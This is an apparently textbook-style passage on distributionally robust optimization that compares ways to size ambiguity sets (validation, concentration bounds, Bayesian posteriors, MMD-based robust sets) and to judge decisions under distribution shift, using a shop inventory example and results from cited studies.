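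The paper recommends estimating both the average and the variance of the reward for each δ. The decision maker resamples the records, solves the robust problem on each resample, and evaluates the resulting decisions on the original records. They then plot the average against the variance and choose the δ beyond which further cuts in variance start to lower the average substantially. For the portfolio, this gave a δ between 2 and 5. On three later 50-month periods, more robustness again lowered both the average and the variance. The decision maker must still judge how much average reward to give up for a cut in variance.

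The theorem behind this covers small δ and smooth rewards, and the shop's profit is not smooth. But the researchers also simulated an inventory problem with the same kind of profit and found the same pattern. The estimated curve was less accurate with 10 records than with 50.

Anyone who cares only about average performance might even prefer to optimize for the most favourable nearby distribution, the opposite of robustness, since this sometimes does better on new data. According to *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, however, such optimistic decisions are more sensitive to errors in the model. A validation score based on the average would not reveal this sensitivity.

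### How validation goes wrong

With 30 records, an 80/20 split leaves the investor six for validation. The worst 20% of six losses is little more than one record, so most of the score depends on that record. Cross-validation averages five such scores, but each is just as noisy.

If the shop that loses power on 5% of days happens to have no power cut in its ten records, every resample averages 920, and so do the days left out of it. The bootstrap then selects a radius of zero and certifies an average profit of 920, when the true average is 862.50. No way of splitting the records can reveal a rare loss that none of them contains. The shop needs outside knowledge, such as the lowest profit it could make in a day.

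A rare event that does appear in the records can make the radius too large. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) sets a radius by measuring the distance from each resample to the original distribution and taking a high percentile of those distances. If one of ten records is extreme, a resample that misses it or contains it twice is far from the original, which increases the radius. To address this, the paper combines the Wasserstein distance with KL divergence and calibrates the result on the same resamples, but the resulting optimization problem is harder to solve.

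Random folds place validation days between training days. If demand is drifting, records from Tuesday and Thursday are a better guide to Wednesday's demand than to next month's. Training on earlier records and validating on later ones is a fairer test, though it still only measures the effect of changes that have already happened.

The coverage theorems assume a radius fixed before anyone sees the data, so they do not apply to a radius chosen because it scored well. On average, the winning score also overstates how well the radius will perform, because the optimizer's curse affects a choice among radii just as it affects a choice among orders. An estimate without this bias requires a third group of records, used for neither the decision nor the radius, which a shop with only ten records can hardly spare.

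### Guarantees or validation

*A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) makes the best theoretical case for choosing the radius from a guarantee. It extends the large-deviation argument for likelihood sets to data that need not be independent draws. The process that generates the data determines the shape of the ambiguity set. On this view, robust optimization is the statistically optimal way to turn data into decisions.

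*Robust Sample Average Approximation* uses a set containing every distribution that a statistical test would not reject given the records, and its certificate has a guarantee for finite samples. The alternative, choosing a decision with half of the records and checking it on the other half, leaves less data for the decision. The paper also finds that plain sample-average decisions can change a lot after small changes in the data, while the robust ones are stable.

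A guarantee holds at a chosen confidence level, but the theory does not determine which level leads to good decisions. Gotoh and colleagues see no reason why a level of 90% or 95% should be related to performance on new data, and their portfolio results support this view. Validation measures that performance directly, and in the ten-asset experiment it produced radii far smaller than the concentration bound did. The difference in radius has since narrowed, because newer guarantees for a single decision also allow radii that shrink like 1/√N.

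Whether to set the radius by validation or from a bound should depend on how informative the records are. A retailer with 3,000 similar days of sales and an order to place every morning can rely on validation, because the data include enough bad days and the retailer will soon notice a poor radius. Someone making a single large commitment from ten records should prefer a bound based on the known range of outcomes, even though it will probably be too cautious.

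Conformal prediction, a way of setting limits for the next observation, can provide a first Wasserstein radius to try. To cover the next day's demand with 80% probability, it uses the ninth smallest of the shop's ten records, 120, instead of the eighth, 110, so the difference of 10 is a natural starting radius. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recommends this value only as a reference, since a set of that radius is not guaranteed to contain the true distribution.

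### Learning the centre and the radius together

Recent methods train one model to predict the nominal distribution and another to predict the radius, so the set can widen in uncertain periods. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) applies this to daily investment in 20 large American companies, using 1,129 days for training, the next 410 for validation, and the following 515 for testing.

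| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.9% | 0.49 | – |
| Learned forecast, no robustness | −25.2% | −0.74 | – |
| Learned forecast, one radius chosen by validation | 27.5% | 1.34 | 35.4 |
| Learned forecast, learned radius | 26.3% | 1.30 | 24.3 |

Robustness greatly improved results with the learned forecast, but a learned radius that varied from day to day did no better overall than a fixed one. The learned radius was smaller on average and slightly reduced the worst monthly loss. It covered the realized outcome on 75.5% of days, against a target of 90%, because the training also rewarded small radii and good returns. Without the part of the training that calibrates the radius, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. These figures all come from a single test period of about two years, so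 the gap between the last two rows could easily be chance.

Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, tests the idea on thousands of simulated problems where the true distribution is known. A model predicts the distance between the nominal and true distributions. Guo then measures how far the predictions fall short on a separate group of problems and adds a margin large enough to cover 95% of those shortfalls. In 25,000 inventory problems, the resulting sets contained the true distribution 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.1% for sets centred on the records with a bootstrap radius. However, the decisions were worse than the best possible ones by an average of 1.22, compared with 0.68 for the bootstrap sets, because the learned centre led to poorer orders and the radius could not change them.

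In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems, the learned sets contained the true distribution 95.3% of the time and the bootstrap sets never did, by an approximate measure of distance. Every certificate still held under both methods, and the average results were almost identical, even though the learned sets were nearly five times as wide.

Coverage also depended on the new problems resembling the old ones. When Guo deliberately gave the forecasting model the wrong form, coverage fell to 19.4%, while sets built from the records without the forecast still had 68.9% coverage. Zhou and colleagues use held-out records to correct the forecast as well as to size the set around it. In their synthetic tests, this gave better decisions than keeping the original model or refitting it, especially where the model's form was wrong and refitting could not help.

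Guo also followed one sequence of 1,500 observations in which the distribution changed abruptly. A margin fixed in advance gave 59.3% coverage, and a radius that adapted to recent misses gave 94.9%. The adaptive radius needed 123 observations to recover after the change, or about four months for a shop with one record a day.

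## Building the set from a Bayesian posterior

With only ten records, the shop gets a very wide set from the bounds and a noisy radius from validation. But it may know more than the records show, such as how demand behaved at another branch, or that sales come from many customers who decide independently. Bayesian statistics combines such knowledge with the records. The shop starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each candidate for the true distribution. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the records under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one. These new probabilities form the posterior, which the shop can use to build an ambiguity set.

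### Credible regions and confidence sets

Suppose the shop wants to estimate the share of days on which demand exceeds 115, and its prior treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Two of the ten records exceed 115, so the posterior mean is 25%. A 95% credible region is any region that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end gives the region from 6% to 52%.

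A 95% confidence set contains the true share in at least 95% of the datasets that could arise, whatever that share is. A credible region doesn't guarantee this. If the true share were 0.1%, ten days of records would almost never include such a day, and the region would then run from 0.23% to 28%. It would miss the truth every time. But shares that small are very unlikely under the prior, and if true shares varied from shop to shop as the prior assumes, the region would contain the true share for 95% of shops.

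In return, the Bayesian statement holds the data fixed, so it still applies to a decision computed from those data. Petrik and Russell (2019) use this in *Beyond Confidence Regions* to guarantee the result of such a decision. A frequentist guarantee for one fixed order weakens when the shop picks the order from the records, because the order then changes from dataset to dataset. Given the ten records, the order is fixed, so a 95% posterior probability applies to the chosen order too. This removes the optimizer's curse to the extent that the prior is right.

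### Credible regions in sequential decisions

Petrik and Russell study Markov decision processes, in which each action earns a reward and moves the decision maker from one state to another at random. The probabilities of reaching each next state, called transition probabilities, are unknown. The robust version gives each state-action pair its own ambiguity set of transition probabilities. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it can't exceed 2.

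With S states, A actions and a total failure probability of δ, the radius for one pair is the smallest ψ that satisfies

$$\Pr\big(\|p^*-\bar p\|_1>\psi \,\big|\, \text{data}\big)<\frac{\delta}{SA}$$

where p* is the true vector of transition probabilities and p̄ is its posterior average. A computer draws many vectors from the posterior, averages them to get p̄, sorts their distances from p̄, and reads off the distance that all but a share δ/(SA) of them stay within.

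The usual alternative is a concentration bound, which is valid whatever the true transition probabilities are. For example, suppose one state-action pair has ten recorded transitions, with 3, 2 and 5 going to three different states. At the 90% level, the concentration bound needs a radius of 0.94, while the credible region under a uniform prior needs only about 0.5.

Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, measured the effect in RiverSwim, a standard test problem where a swimmer can struggle upstream toward a large reward or drift to a small one. They computed the return that each set could guarantee with 95% confidence, using 100 simulated transitions per state. The credible region guaranteed 2,278. The concentration bound and several other frequentist sets guaranteed 490, which is probably the return from drifting to the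 small reward.

Changing the shape of the credible region raised the guarantee to 21,591. Russel and colleagues weighted the distance so that changing the probability of a very good or very bad state uses up more of the radius, which limits the harm the opponent can do. They then recomputed the radius for the new distance from the posterior draws. The weights depend on an estimate of each state's value, which the shop could take from its data without weakening the credible guarantee, since the data are fixed.

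### Smaller sets that rarely contain the truth

A credible region protects every possible decision at once, although the decision maker will use only one. Petrik and Russell describe a weaker requirement that Vishal Gupta had studied. For each loss separately, the worst case over the set must be a valid bound with 95% posterior probability. Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) write in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* that Gupta, in his 2019 paper on near-optimal Bayesian ambiguity sets, looks for the smallest convex set that meets such a posterior guarantee.

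As with the chi-square radii, a set that only has to give a valid certificate can be much smaller than one that has to contain the true distribution. If demand can take only the seven recorded values and the posterior is roughly normal, the smaller set contains the true distribution with a posterior probability of only 16%, but its certificate for the chosen order holds with 95% probability.

Petrik and Russell propose an algorithm that protects only the decisions the calculation is likely to produce. It builds the smallest set that is safe for a short list of candidate value functions, which give the long-run worth of each state, and then solves the robust problem. If the set is not safe for the solution's own value function, the algorithm adds that function to the list and repeats. This process is not guaranteed to end, so they suggest falling back on credible regions after a fixed number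 of rounds.

They tested the algorithm on a single move to one of five states, worth 1 to 5, with 200 simulated datasets for each sample size and a target confidence level of 95%. The certificates from the concentration bound and the credible region never failed, so both sets were larger than necessary. The adapted set failed 5% of the time, as intended. In two complete decision problems, RiverSwim and the control of a growing population, no robust method ever failed, so even the adapted sets were too conservative there.

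### Averaging worst cases or averaging distributions

Many shops would assume a family of distributions, such as all normal distributions, and use the records to learn its parameters θ. Writing P_θ for a member of the family and Π for the posterior over θ, Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, solve

$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\Big[\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\theta)\le r}\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(x,\xi)]\Big]$$

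One approach puts a KL set around each distribution in the model family, finds the worst case in each set, and averages the worst cases over the posterior. The KL sets allow for a true distribution outside the family.

The result is an average of bounds, so it may not be a bound itself. If the true θ is less favourable than most values drawn from the posterior, the true loss can exceed the reported value. There is also no single worst-case distribution for the shop to inspect.

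Dellaporta and colleagues return to an ordinary worst case over one set, and they propose two ways to build it:

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{predictive}}=\Big\{Q:\ \mathrm{KL}\big(Q,\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}[P_\theta]\big)\le r\Big\}$$

$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{expected}}=\Big\{Q:\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q,P_\theta)\big]\le r\Big\}$$

The predictive set is based on a candidate's distance to the posterior predictive, which averages all the members of the family into one distribution. The expected-divergence set is based on the candidate's average distance to the individual members. A candidate can be close to the posterior predictive without being close to the members, but its distance to the posterior predictive never exceeds its average distance to them. At the same radius, the expected-divergence set therefore always lies inside the predictive set.

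Suppose the shop assumes demand is normal with a known standard deviation of 20, and has no prior opinion about the mean. After ten records, the posterior for the mean is centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 6.3. The posterior predictive is normal with a standard deviation of 21, because it includes the uncertainty about the mean. At a radius of 0.2, the lowest average demand in the predictive set is 86.7.

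The average divergence from a candidate Q to the members of the family is KL(Q, N(100, 20²)) + 0.05. The extra 0.05 comes from the posterior's spread and equals 1/(2N). The expected-divergence set of radius 0.2 is therefore an ordinary KL set of radius 0.15 around a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20, and the lowest average demand in it is 89. The expected-divergence set is empty if its radius is below 0.05. Dellaporta and colleagues prove that the same structure holds for every exponential family (a class that includes the normal, exponential and Poisson distributions) when the prior has the standard form that matches the family. The set is then a KL set centred on one member of the family, with its radius reduced by an amount that depends on the posterior.

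Where the average is taken matters most when the standard deviation is also unknown. The posterior predictive is then a Student-t distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the worst-case average of a loss that grows steadily with demand is infinite at any positive radius. In practice, the solver replaces the predictive distribution with a finite number of simulated demands, which gives a finite answer that depends on that number. The expected-divergence set avoids the infinite worst case because its centre is still a normal distribution.

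### Two experiments

Dellaporta and colleagues compared their two sets with Shapiro and colleagues' method on an inventory problem that charges 3 per unsold unit and 8 per unit of unmet demand. They drew 500 datasets of 20 records, solved each problem at 24 radii, and tested every order on 50 new demands. With five products and a correct normal model, both of their sets gave lower average cost and variance than the older method. For single products, the advantage appeared mainly when the solver used only 25 or 100 simulated demands, and with 900 the methods performed about equally. The older method has to simulate both parameters and demands, so it needs more draws for the same accuracy.

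Whether a model did better than the raw records also depended on the number of draws. The Bayesian sets did better than KL and Wasserstein sets around the empirical distribution with 900 simulated demands, but worse with 25.

The second experiment used weekly returns on 28 Dow Jones stocks. Each portfolio was built from 52 weeks of data and tested on the next 12, over 109 periods. The expected-divergence set and the method of Shapiro and colleagues balanced return and variance similarly, and the predictive set did worse. With a normal model and a linear loss, the worst case over the expected-divergence set has an explicit formula, so the problem took about a hundredth of a second to solve, compared with several seconds for the older method of Shapiro and colleagues.

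### When the family is wrong

A credible region contains only distributions from the assumed family. Shapiro and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, as records accumulate the posterior concentrates on the family member with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, even if that member is a poor match.

Suppose the shop assumes that its customers arrive independently, so that daily demand follows a Poisson distribution. A Poisson distribution with an average of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, but the shop's records have a standard deviation of 20, perhaps because rain keeps many customers away at once. The shop's ambiguity set contains every Poisson distribution whose average lies in the 95% credible region, and the worst of them is always the one with the lowest average. The results below assume that the true distribution has the pattern of the ten records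 and that more records arrive in the same pattern.

| Days of records | Credible region for average demand | Robust order | Certificate | True average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.9 to 106.3 | 102 | 724 | 724 |
| 100 | 98.0 to 102.0 | 106 | 756 | 732 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 to 100.6 | 108 | 767 | 736 |

The order improves slightly, but the certificate rises until it exceeds the true profit by 31. With ten days of data, the certificate is only just valid, because the recorded average happens to equal the true one. A slightly busier ten days would have given a false certificate, so a guarantee that should fail at most 5% of the time fails about half the time.

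A simple test would have revealed the problem. For ten records from any Poisson distribution, the sum of squared deviations from the recorded average, divided by that average, should be about 9, and it exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. For the shop, it is 40. With ten records, the test would usually miss smaller departures from the Poisson family.

The shop could also put a KL set around the Poisson distribution, but the set would need a radius of about 0.8 to include bell-shaped demand with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. A set that large also includes Poisson demand that averages only 88. In one experiment by Dellaporta and colleagues, the model was exponential, but 20% of demands came from a separate cluster around 100. Widening the Bayesian sets raised the average cost quickly and hardly reduced its variance.

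This risk comes from the same assumptions that make Bayesian sets small. Petrik and Russell use a Dirichlet prior in some of their tests. For a short list of possible outcomes, this prior allows for every distribution over those outcomes, so the truth can't lie outside the family. With a prior of this kind in RiverSwim, their credible regions improved only slightly on the concentration bound. The improvement was much larger when they assumed normally distributed demand with a known standard deviation, an assumption that can be wrong.

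### Centring the set on a robust posterior

*Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) proposes a remedy called DRO-RoBAS (distributionally robust optimization with robust Bayesian ambiguity sets). It keeps the family but changes how its members are selected from the data, and it replaces KL divergence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest gap between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a chosen class of smooth functions. With the usual bounded classes, a single record, however extreme, can change the MMD only a little.

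The nominal distribution comes from a resampling procedure:

1. Give the records random weights that add up to one.
2. Find the member of the family with the smallest MMD from the weighted records.
3. Repeat many times and average the members found.

The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a chosen MMD of this average, which need not belong to the family. If half the records are near 10 and half near 60, some weightings give a normal distribution centered near 10 and others give one centered near 60, so the average can have two peaks. An ordinary posterior over normal distributions would concentrate on means near 35, where demand almost never falls.

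An example with 20% outliers shows why the change of distance matters. It compared the true distribution with a deliberately bad one whose mean was too high. The average KL divergence from the ordinary posterior was 0.42 for the true distribution and only 0.17 for the bad one, so any set wide enough to include the truth also included the bad distribution. The MMD from the robust centre was 0.55 for the truth and 0.65 for the bad distribution, so a set could include the truth and still exclude the bad distribution.

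The theorem bounds the distance from the set's centre to the truth by the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√N and the MMD between the truth and the nearest member of the model family. More data does not reduce the MMD term, so choosing a radius large enough to cover the truth requires an estimate of how wrong the family is.

The inventory tests used the same costs as before, with 100 datasets of 20 records. When 10% or 20% of the training data were outliers that did not appear in the test data, DRO-RoBAS balanced average cost and variance better than the other Bayesian methods and an MMD set around the empirical distribution. In a portfolio of five assets with 100 records, outliers in three of the assets did not affect DRO-RoBAS but harmed the other methods. At 10% contamination, the empirical MMD set performed as well as DRO-RoBAS once its radius reached 0.2.

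DRO-RoBAS helps little in other cases. When the family was correct and the data were clean, both earlier Bayesian sets did better. When true demand had two peaks and the family was normal, DRO-RoBAS did far better than the earlier Bayesian sets, but the empirical MMD set, which assumes no family, was as good or better. With one product, the empirical set usually had a slightly lower average cost but a higher variance, and with five products both were lower. DRO-RoBAS took between 260 and 310 seconds to solve one inventory problem, while each of the other methods took less than six.

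The tests with outliers also assume that the outliers are mistakes. In one, clean demand averages 25 and 20% of the training records are near 75. An order of 28 is best for clean demand and costs about 18 a day. If the days near 75 are real and keep happening, the same order costs about 90 a day. The records look the same either way, so the shop needs other evidence, such as its till receipts, to tell whether those days happened.

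## Judging a decision when the truth is outside the set

The shop does not know the true distribution, so it cannot check whether that distribution is in its ambiguity set. It can work out how the truth might fall outside the set, how much profit it would then lose at a given order, and how large a change the order can withstand.

### Why the truth ends up outside

The statistical radii allow for sampling error, which shrinks as the shop collects more records from the same source. More records do not correct for a distribution shift, such as one caused by a competitor opening next door, or for a model family that cannot match the truth, such as the Poisson family in the shop's case.

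Some sets give certain outcomes no probability. A KL set centred on the shop's records rules out a demand of 60, however large the set's radius, because no recorded day had that demand. If the source occasionally produces such days, their absence from the records is sampling error, but it can take a lot of data to correct. An event that happens on one day in 1,000 is missing from 100 days of records about 90% of the time. If the cause is new, such as a road closure, old records won't include it, however many there are.

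The decision can also change the distribution. A shop that cuts its order may have bare shelves by the afternoon, and customers may stop coming as a result. Records collected while the shop ordered 115 contain no information about this effect.

### How wrong a certificate can be

With an order of 115, the shop never earns more than 10D − 230 on a day with demand D, so its expected profit is at most 10μ − 230, where μ is mean demand, whatever the shape of the distribution. The certificate of 720 from the moment set is therefore false whenever the true mean is below 95.

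That is the most favourable case, in which the shop never turns a customer away. If every recorded demand simply falls by the same amount, the certificate fails much sooner:

| Set | Certificate for 115 | Fails if every demand falls by more than | Always fails if mean demand is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment set, exact mean and variance | 720 | 2.5 | 95 |
| Delage and Ye's set, as sized earlier | 670 | 8.3 | 90 |
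| Wasserstein set, radius 5 | 690 | 6.1 | 92 |
| KL set, radius 0.5 | 586 | 17.7 | 81.6 |

The KL certificate still holds after the largest fall, even though the KL set contains none of these lowered distributions. The set includes distributions with many more slow days, which cost the shop about as much as a general decline of 17 or 18 units. This match is a coincidence that the shop can't count on.

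For a Wasserstein set, the error has a limit. Let d be the distance from the nominal distribution to the true one, r the radius, and L the steepest slope of the loss. If d is larger than r, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[\ell(x,\xi)\right]\;\le\;\hat J+L\,(d-r)$$

To see why, take a mixture that gives the true distribution weight r/d and the nominal distribution the rest. The mixture is at most r from the nominal distribution, so it is in the set and the certificate covers it. It is at most d − r from the truth, and moving probability that far can add at most L(d − r) to the average loss.

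Suppose the shop uses a radius of 5 and every demand falls by 20. The remaining distance is 15 and the slope is 10, so the shop earns at least 690 − 150 = 540. It actually earns 565. The floor is the same for any radius up to 20, because a larger radius lowers the certificate by as much as it shrinks the extra term.

The same argument works for any set if d − r is replaced by the distance from the truth to the nearest member of the set, but it needs a limit on the slope. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, give an example where the slope has no limit. A planner places a hub, and each customer's frustration is the square of the distance to it. Moving 1% of the customers 100 km away uses a radius of only 1 and adds about 100 to the average squared distance. They prove that for a small radius the best possible certificate is at least half the radius times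 the size of the region where customers might live. If that region is unbounded, no positive radius gives a finite certificate.

### Where the KL bound stops

A KL set has a similar bound as long as the true distribution gives probability only to outcomes that the nominal distribution includes. If the true distribution has divergence d from the nominal one, the loss exceeds the certificate by at most λ(d − r), where r is the radius and λ is the multiplier from the duality formula. For the shop, λ is about 144 at r = 0.5. If the true divergence is 0.63, the order earns at least 586 − 144 × 0.13, or about 567.

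If an outcome that can occur has zero probability in the nominal distribution, the KL divergence is infinite and the bound is uninformative. If true demand matches the records except that the slowest day brings 69 customers instead of 70, the shop loses 1 a day on average. If instead nobody comes on half of all days, it loses 485 a day on average. The KL divergence from the records is infinite in both cases, despite the large difference in losses.

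Any limit on the loss must then come from something other than the set. The shop can never lose more than 230 in a day, because that is what the stock costs. A supplier that pays a penalty for every unit it fails to deliver has no such limit.

### Compared with the best decision for the new conditions

A valid floor can still belong to a poor decision. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, therefore compare the robust decision with the best one under the new distribution. For a Wasserstein set, they prove that the excess loss is at most

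$$L\,\max(d-r,0)\;+\;\Lambda_r\;+\;(J_S-J_T)\;+\;\text{sampling error}$$

Here d is the distance between the old and new true distributions. Λ_r is the caution term, the amount by which the worst distribution within r raises the loss of the decision that was best under the old distribution. J_S and J_T are the best achievable losses under the old and new distributions. The sampling error shrinks at the rate 1/√N. For the ordinary rule, which optimizes directly against the records, the corresponding bound has L × d in place of the first two terms.

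Raising the radius lowers the first term and raises the second. For the shop, Λ_r is 10r at any radius up to 74, so the two terms add up to 10 times the larger of the shift d and the radius r. The ordinary rule's bound is 10d. The robust bound is therefore never better than the ordinary one here, and it is worse if the radius exceeds the shift.

The same holds beyond the shop example. With unlimited data, the ordinary rule picks the decision that was best under the old distribution, and by definition its loss rises by at most Λ_d when the distribution moves a distance d. Λ_d is at most Λ_r when d is within the radius r, and at most Λ_r + L(d − r) when d exceeds it. The ordinary decision therefore has a guarantee at least as good as the one the theorem gives the robust decision. The theorem bounds how much a robust decision deteriorates as the shift grows, but showing that it deteriorates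 less than the ordinary decision requires experiments or an argument specific to the problem.

Li and colleagues also show that the ordinary rule's bound can be exact. In their example, the loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 under the old distribution. The ordinary choice is x = 1. If z then moves to a new fixed value, the excess loss equals the bound. The robust choice at any radius below 1 is also x = 1, so its excess loss is the same.

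### Plotting the worst case against the radius

The shop can examine an order without knowing the right radius. It can hold the order fixed, calculate its worst average profit at every radius, and look for the radius where that profit becomes unacceptable. Kurtz and van Parys work with this function, the worst-case cost of a fixed decision at each level of error. They have in mind machine-learning predictions, which are often accurate but have formal error bounds too loose to give a useful set.

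Suppose the shop pays 500 a day in rent and wages. For two orders, the table shows how large each kind of change can be before profit falls to 500.

| Kind of change | Order of 115 | Order of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every demand falls by the same amount | 27 | 29 |
| Wasserstein radius | 24 | 22 |
| KL radius | 1.45 | 2.3 |

The Wasserstein curve for 115 is a straight line, 740 − 10r. The line for 100 is 20 lower over the relevant range, so a shop that looked only at this plot would never choose 100. But the Wasserstein worst case does not change demand on the busiest days. In a general decline, demand falls on those days too, and an order of 100 does better than 115 once every demand has fallen by more than 8.3.

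The KL radius of 1.45 is hard to interpret by itself, so the shop should look at the distribution behind it, in which demand is 70 on about three days in four. The owner can probably judge whether that demand pattern is believable.

The KL curve for an order of 115 also levels off at 470, the profit on the slowest recorded day. If rent and wages were 450, the curve would never fall that low and the order would look safe at any radius, even though a day with 60 customers earns only 370. A plot based on reweighting the recorded days should therefore come with a second plot that allows values outside the data.

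Small radii also lower the certificate more than their size suggests, because the worst-case loss grows fastest near the nominal distribution. For 115, increasing the KL radius from 0 to 0.135 lowers the certificate by 81, while increasing it from 0.5 to 0.63 lowers it by only 17.

When the mix of groups a classifier serves changes, the curve falls from its average accuracy to its accuracy on the worst group. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports both accuracies for five tabular datasets. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, averaged 72.9% accuracy and 46.0% on the worst group.

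### Sizing a set from past changes

A radius for distribution shift has to come from information about shifts, and the simplest source is the business's own past. For two periods with equal numbers of days, you can compute the Wasserstein distance by sorting both lists of daily demand and averaging the absolute differences between matching entries.

Suppose the ten days before the shop's records had demands of 60, 70, 80, 80, 90, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The distance to the current records is 7. This distance is not evidence of a shift, because two samples of ten from the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 are about 10 apart on average. With 90 days in each sample, the average falls to about 3.7.

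A shop with three years of quarterly records has eleven changes from one quarter to the next. If the next change comes from the same process, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the twelve, so the chance that it will be the largest is 1 in 12. A set centred on the latest quarter, with the largest past change as its radius, will therefore contain next quarter's records with a probability of about 92%. When it does, the average profit the shop earns that quarter is at least the certificate. The shop should not subtract the part of that change due to chance, because next quarter's records will also depend on chance.

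The weak point is the assumption that the next change will resemble past ones. Three years of data without a new competitor can't show how much business a new one would take. Seasonal businesses should also compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, because otherwise the radius will mostly measure seasonal variation.

### Detection-error probabilities

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use a different test to keep worst cases believable. They calculate how often a statistician would confuse the worst-case distribution with the nominal one. The statistician sees N records from one of the two and picks the distribution that gives those records the higher probability. The detection-error probability is the average of two error rates, the rate of picking the worst case when the nominal distribution is true and the rate of the reverse mistake. At 50%, the statistician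 cannot use the records to tell the two apart. If the value is near zero, the statistician would almost certainly have detected the worst case from the records if it were true.

For normal demand with a known standard deviation, the KL worst case for a linear loss shifts the mean by √(2r) standard deviations. The detection-error probability is then

$$\Phi\left(-\sqrt{rN/2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With ten records, it is 38% at a radius of 0.02, 16% at 0.192 and 6% at 0.5. A shop that insists on at least 10% would use a radius of at most 0.33, which gives a certificate of about 614 for its order of 115.

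The permitted radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With 1,000 records it would be 0.0033, too small to allow for any serious shift. The test measures whether a distribution is compatible with past data, and past data can't rule out a competitor opening tomorrow. To use the test for shifts, the shop could set N to the number of days it would trade before reviewing its order. With a review every 30 days, the radius would be 0.11. Larger shifts would probably show up by the review, when the shop could respond to them.

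### Robust and ordinary rules for replacing bus engines

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (Blesch and Eisenhauer, 2021) scores robust and ordinary rules over a range of true distributions. It uses data on a fleet of buses that the economist John Rust made famous in 1987. Each month a manager either maintains a bus, which costs more as its mileage rises, or replaces the engine, which costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero. The manager doesn't know how far the bus will travel next month. The robust rules use KL sets around the observed frequencies, sized by chi-square percentiles to contain the true distribution with a chosen confidence.

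Blesch and Eisenhauer first simulated 1,000 buses for 100,000 months under the worst-case distribution from a 95% set. The ordinary rule did about 14% worse than its own forecast. They then moved the true distribution away from the data along a series of worst-case distributions. The rule from a 95% set beat the ordinary rule only when the truth was at least as far out as the worst case of a 50% set. The rule from a 50% set beat it only when the truth was at least as far out as roughly the worst case of a 20% set.

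The second experiment dropped the assumption that the truth was a worst case. It took a grid of distributions over three possible monthly mileages, drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each, and calculated the average performance of rules with confidence levels from 0 to 100%. The best level depended on how the researchers combined the results:

| Criterion | Best confidence level for the set |
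|---|---|
| Highest worst-case performance over all distributions (maximin) | 36% |
| Smallest maximum regret | 10% |
| Average performance, all distributions equally likely | 0% (the ordinary rule) |

Even under the maximin criterion, the most cautious of these, the best set was much smaller than the usual 95% set. The ordinary rule ranked last on that criterion and first on the average criterion. At a 10% confidence level, neither the robust rule nor the ordinary rule was better for every distribution on the grid.

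Two features of the design limit the result. The study raised maintenance and replacement costs above Rust's estimates, because at the original costs the uncertainty about mileage barely affected decisions. Also, a sample of 55 observations almost always includes every possible mileage, since each has a probability of at least 0.1. The experiment therefore tests the effect of wrong frequencies but not of unseen outcomes.

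### Inventory tests with a known shift

Li and colleagues tested robust orders on two products, each with normally distributed demand and a mean of 50. Each unit short costs 3 for one product and 5 for the other, and each unit left over costs 1. An ordinary Wasserstein set would have left the order unchanged, as in the shop example, so they used a set of normal distributions whose mean could move by up to the radius.

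The robust method received the exact size of the shift but not its direction, which was drawn at random 500 times. As the shift grew, the robust orders tended to do better than the ordinary ones, though not in every direction. The robust method stocks more of the product with the higher shortage cost, which gains a lot if demand for that product rises and loses less if demand for the other product rises. When the shift was mainly toward the other product and the radius was several times too large, the robust orders were clearly worse than the ordinary ones.

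The costs mattered as much in a second test with ten stores that could order stock in advance or pay 30 per unit for an emergency delivery. Average demand rose, and the robust method was given the direction of the change but not its size. When it underestimated the rise, it generally beat the ordinary rule, which ordered too little. When it overestimated the rise and advance stock cost only 5 a unit, it ordered far more than the stores needed and did substantially worse than the ordinary rule. At 20 a unit, the same overestimate did much less harm.

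### Robust learning under real shifts

Machine-learning benchmarks that train a model on data from one place or time and test it on another have generally not shown robust training to beat ordinary training. *ODP-Bench* (2025) states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training on shifted data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) notes the same about many robust methods in earlier benchmarks, mostly on images and text.

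*Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts* (2023) measured accuracy at eleven increasing degrees of shift, much like an experimental version of the shop's plot. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 81.5% at the mildest degree to 14.5% at the most severe with ordinary training, and from 81.7% to 15.3% with group-robust training, which minimizes the error on the worst group in the training data. The gap between the two was always less than two percentage points, and at the severe end it was smaller than the variation between runs.

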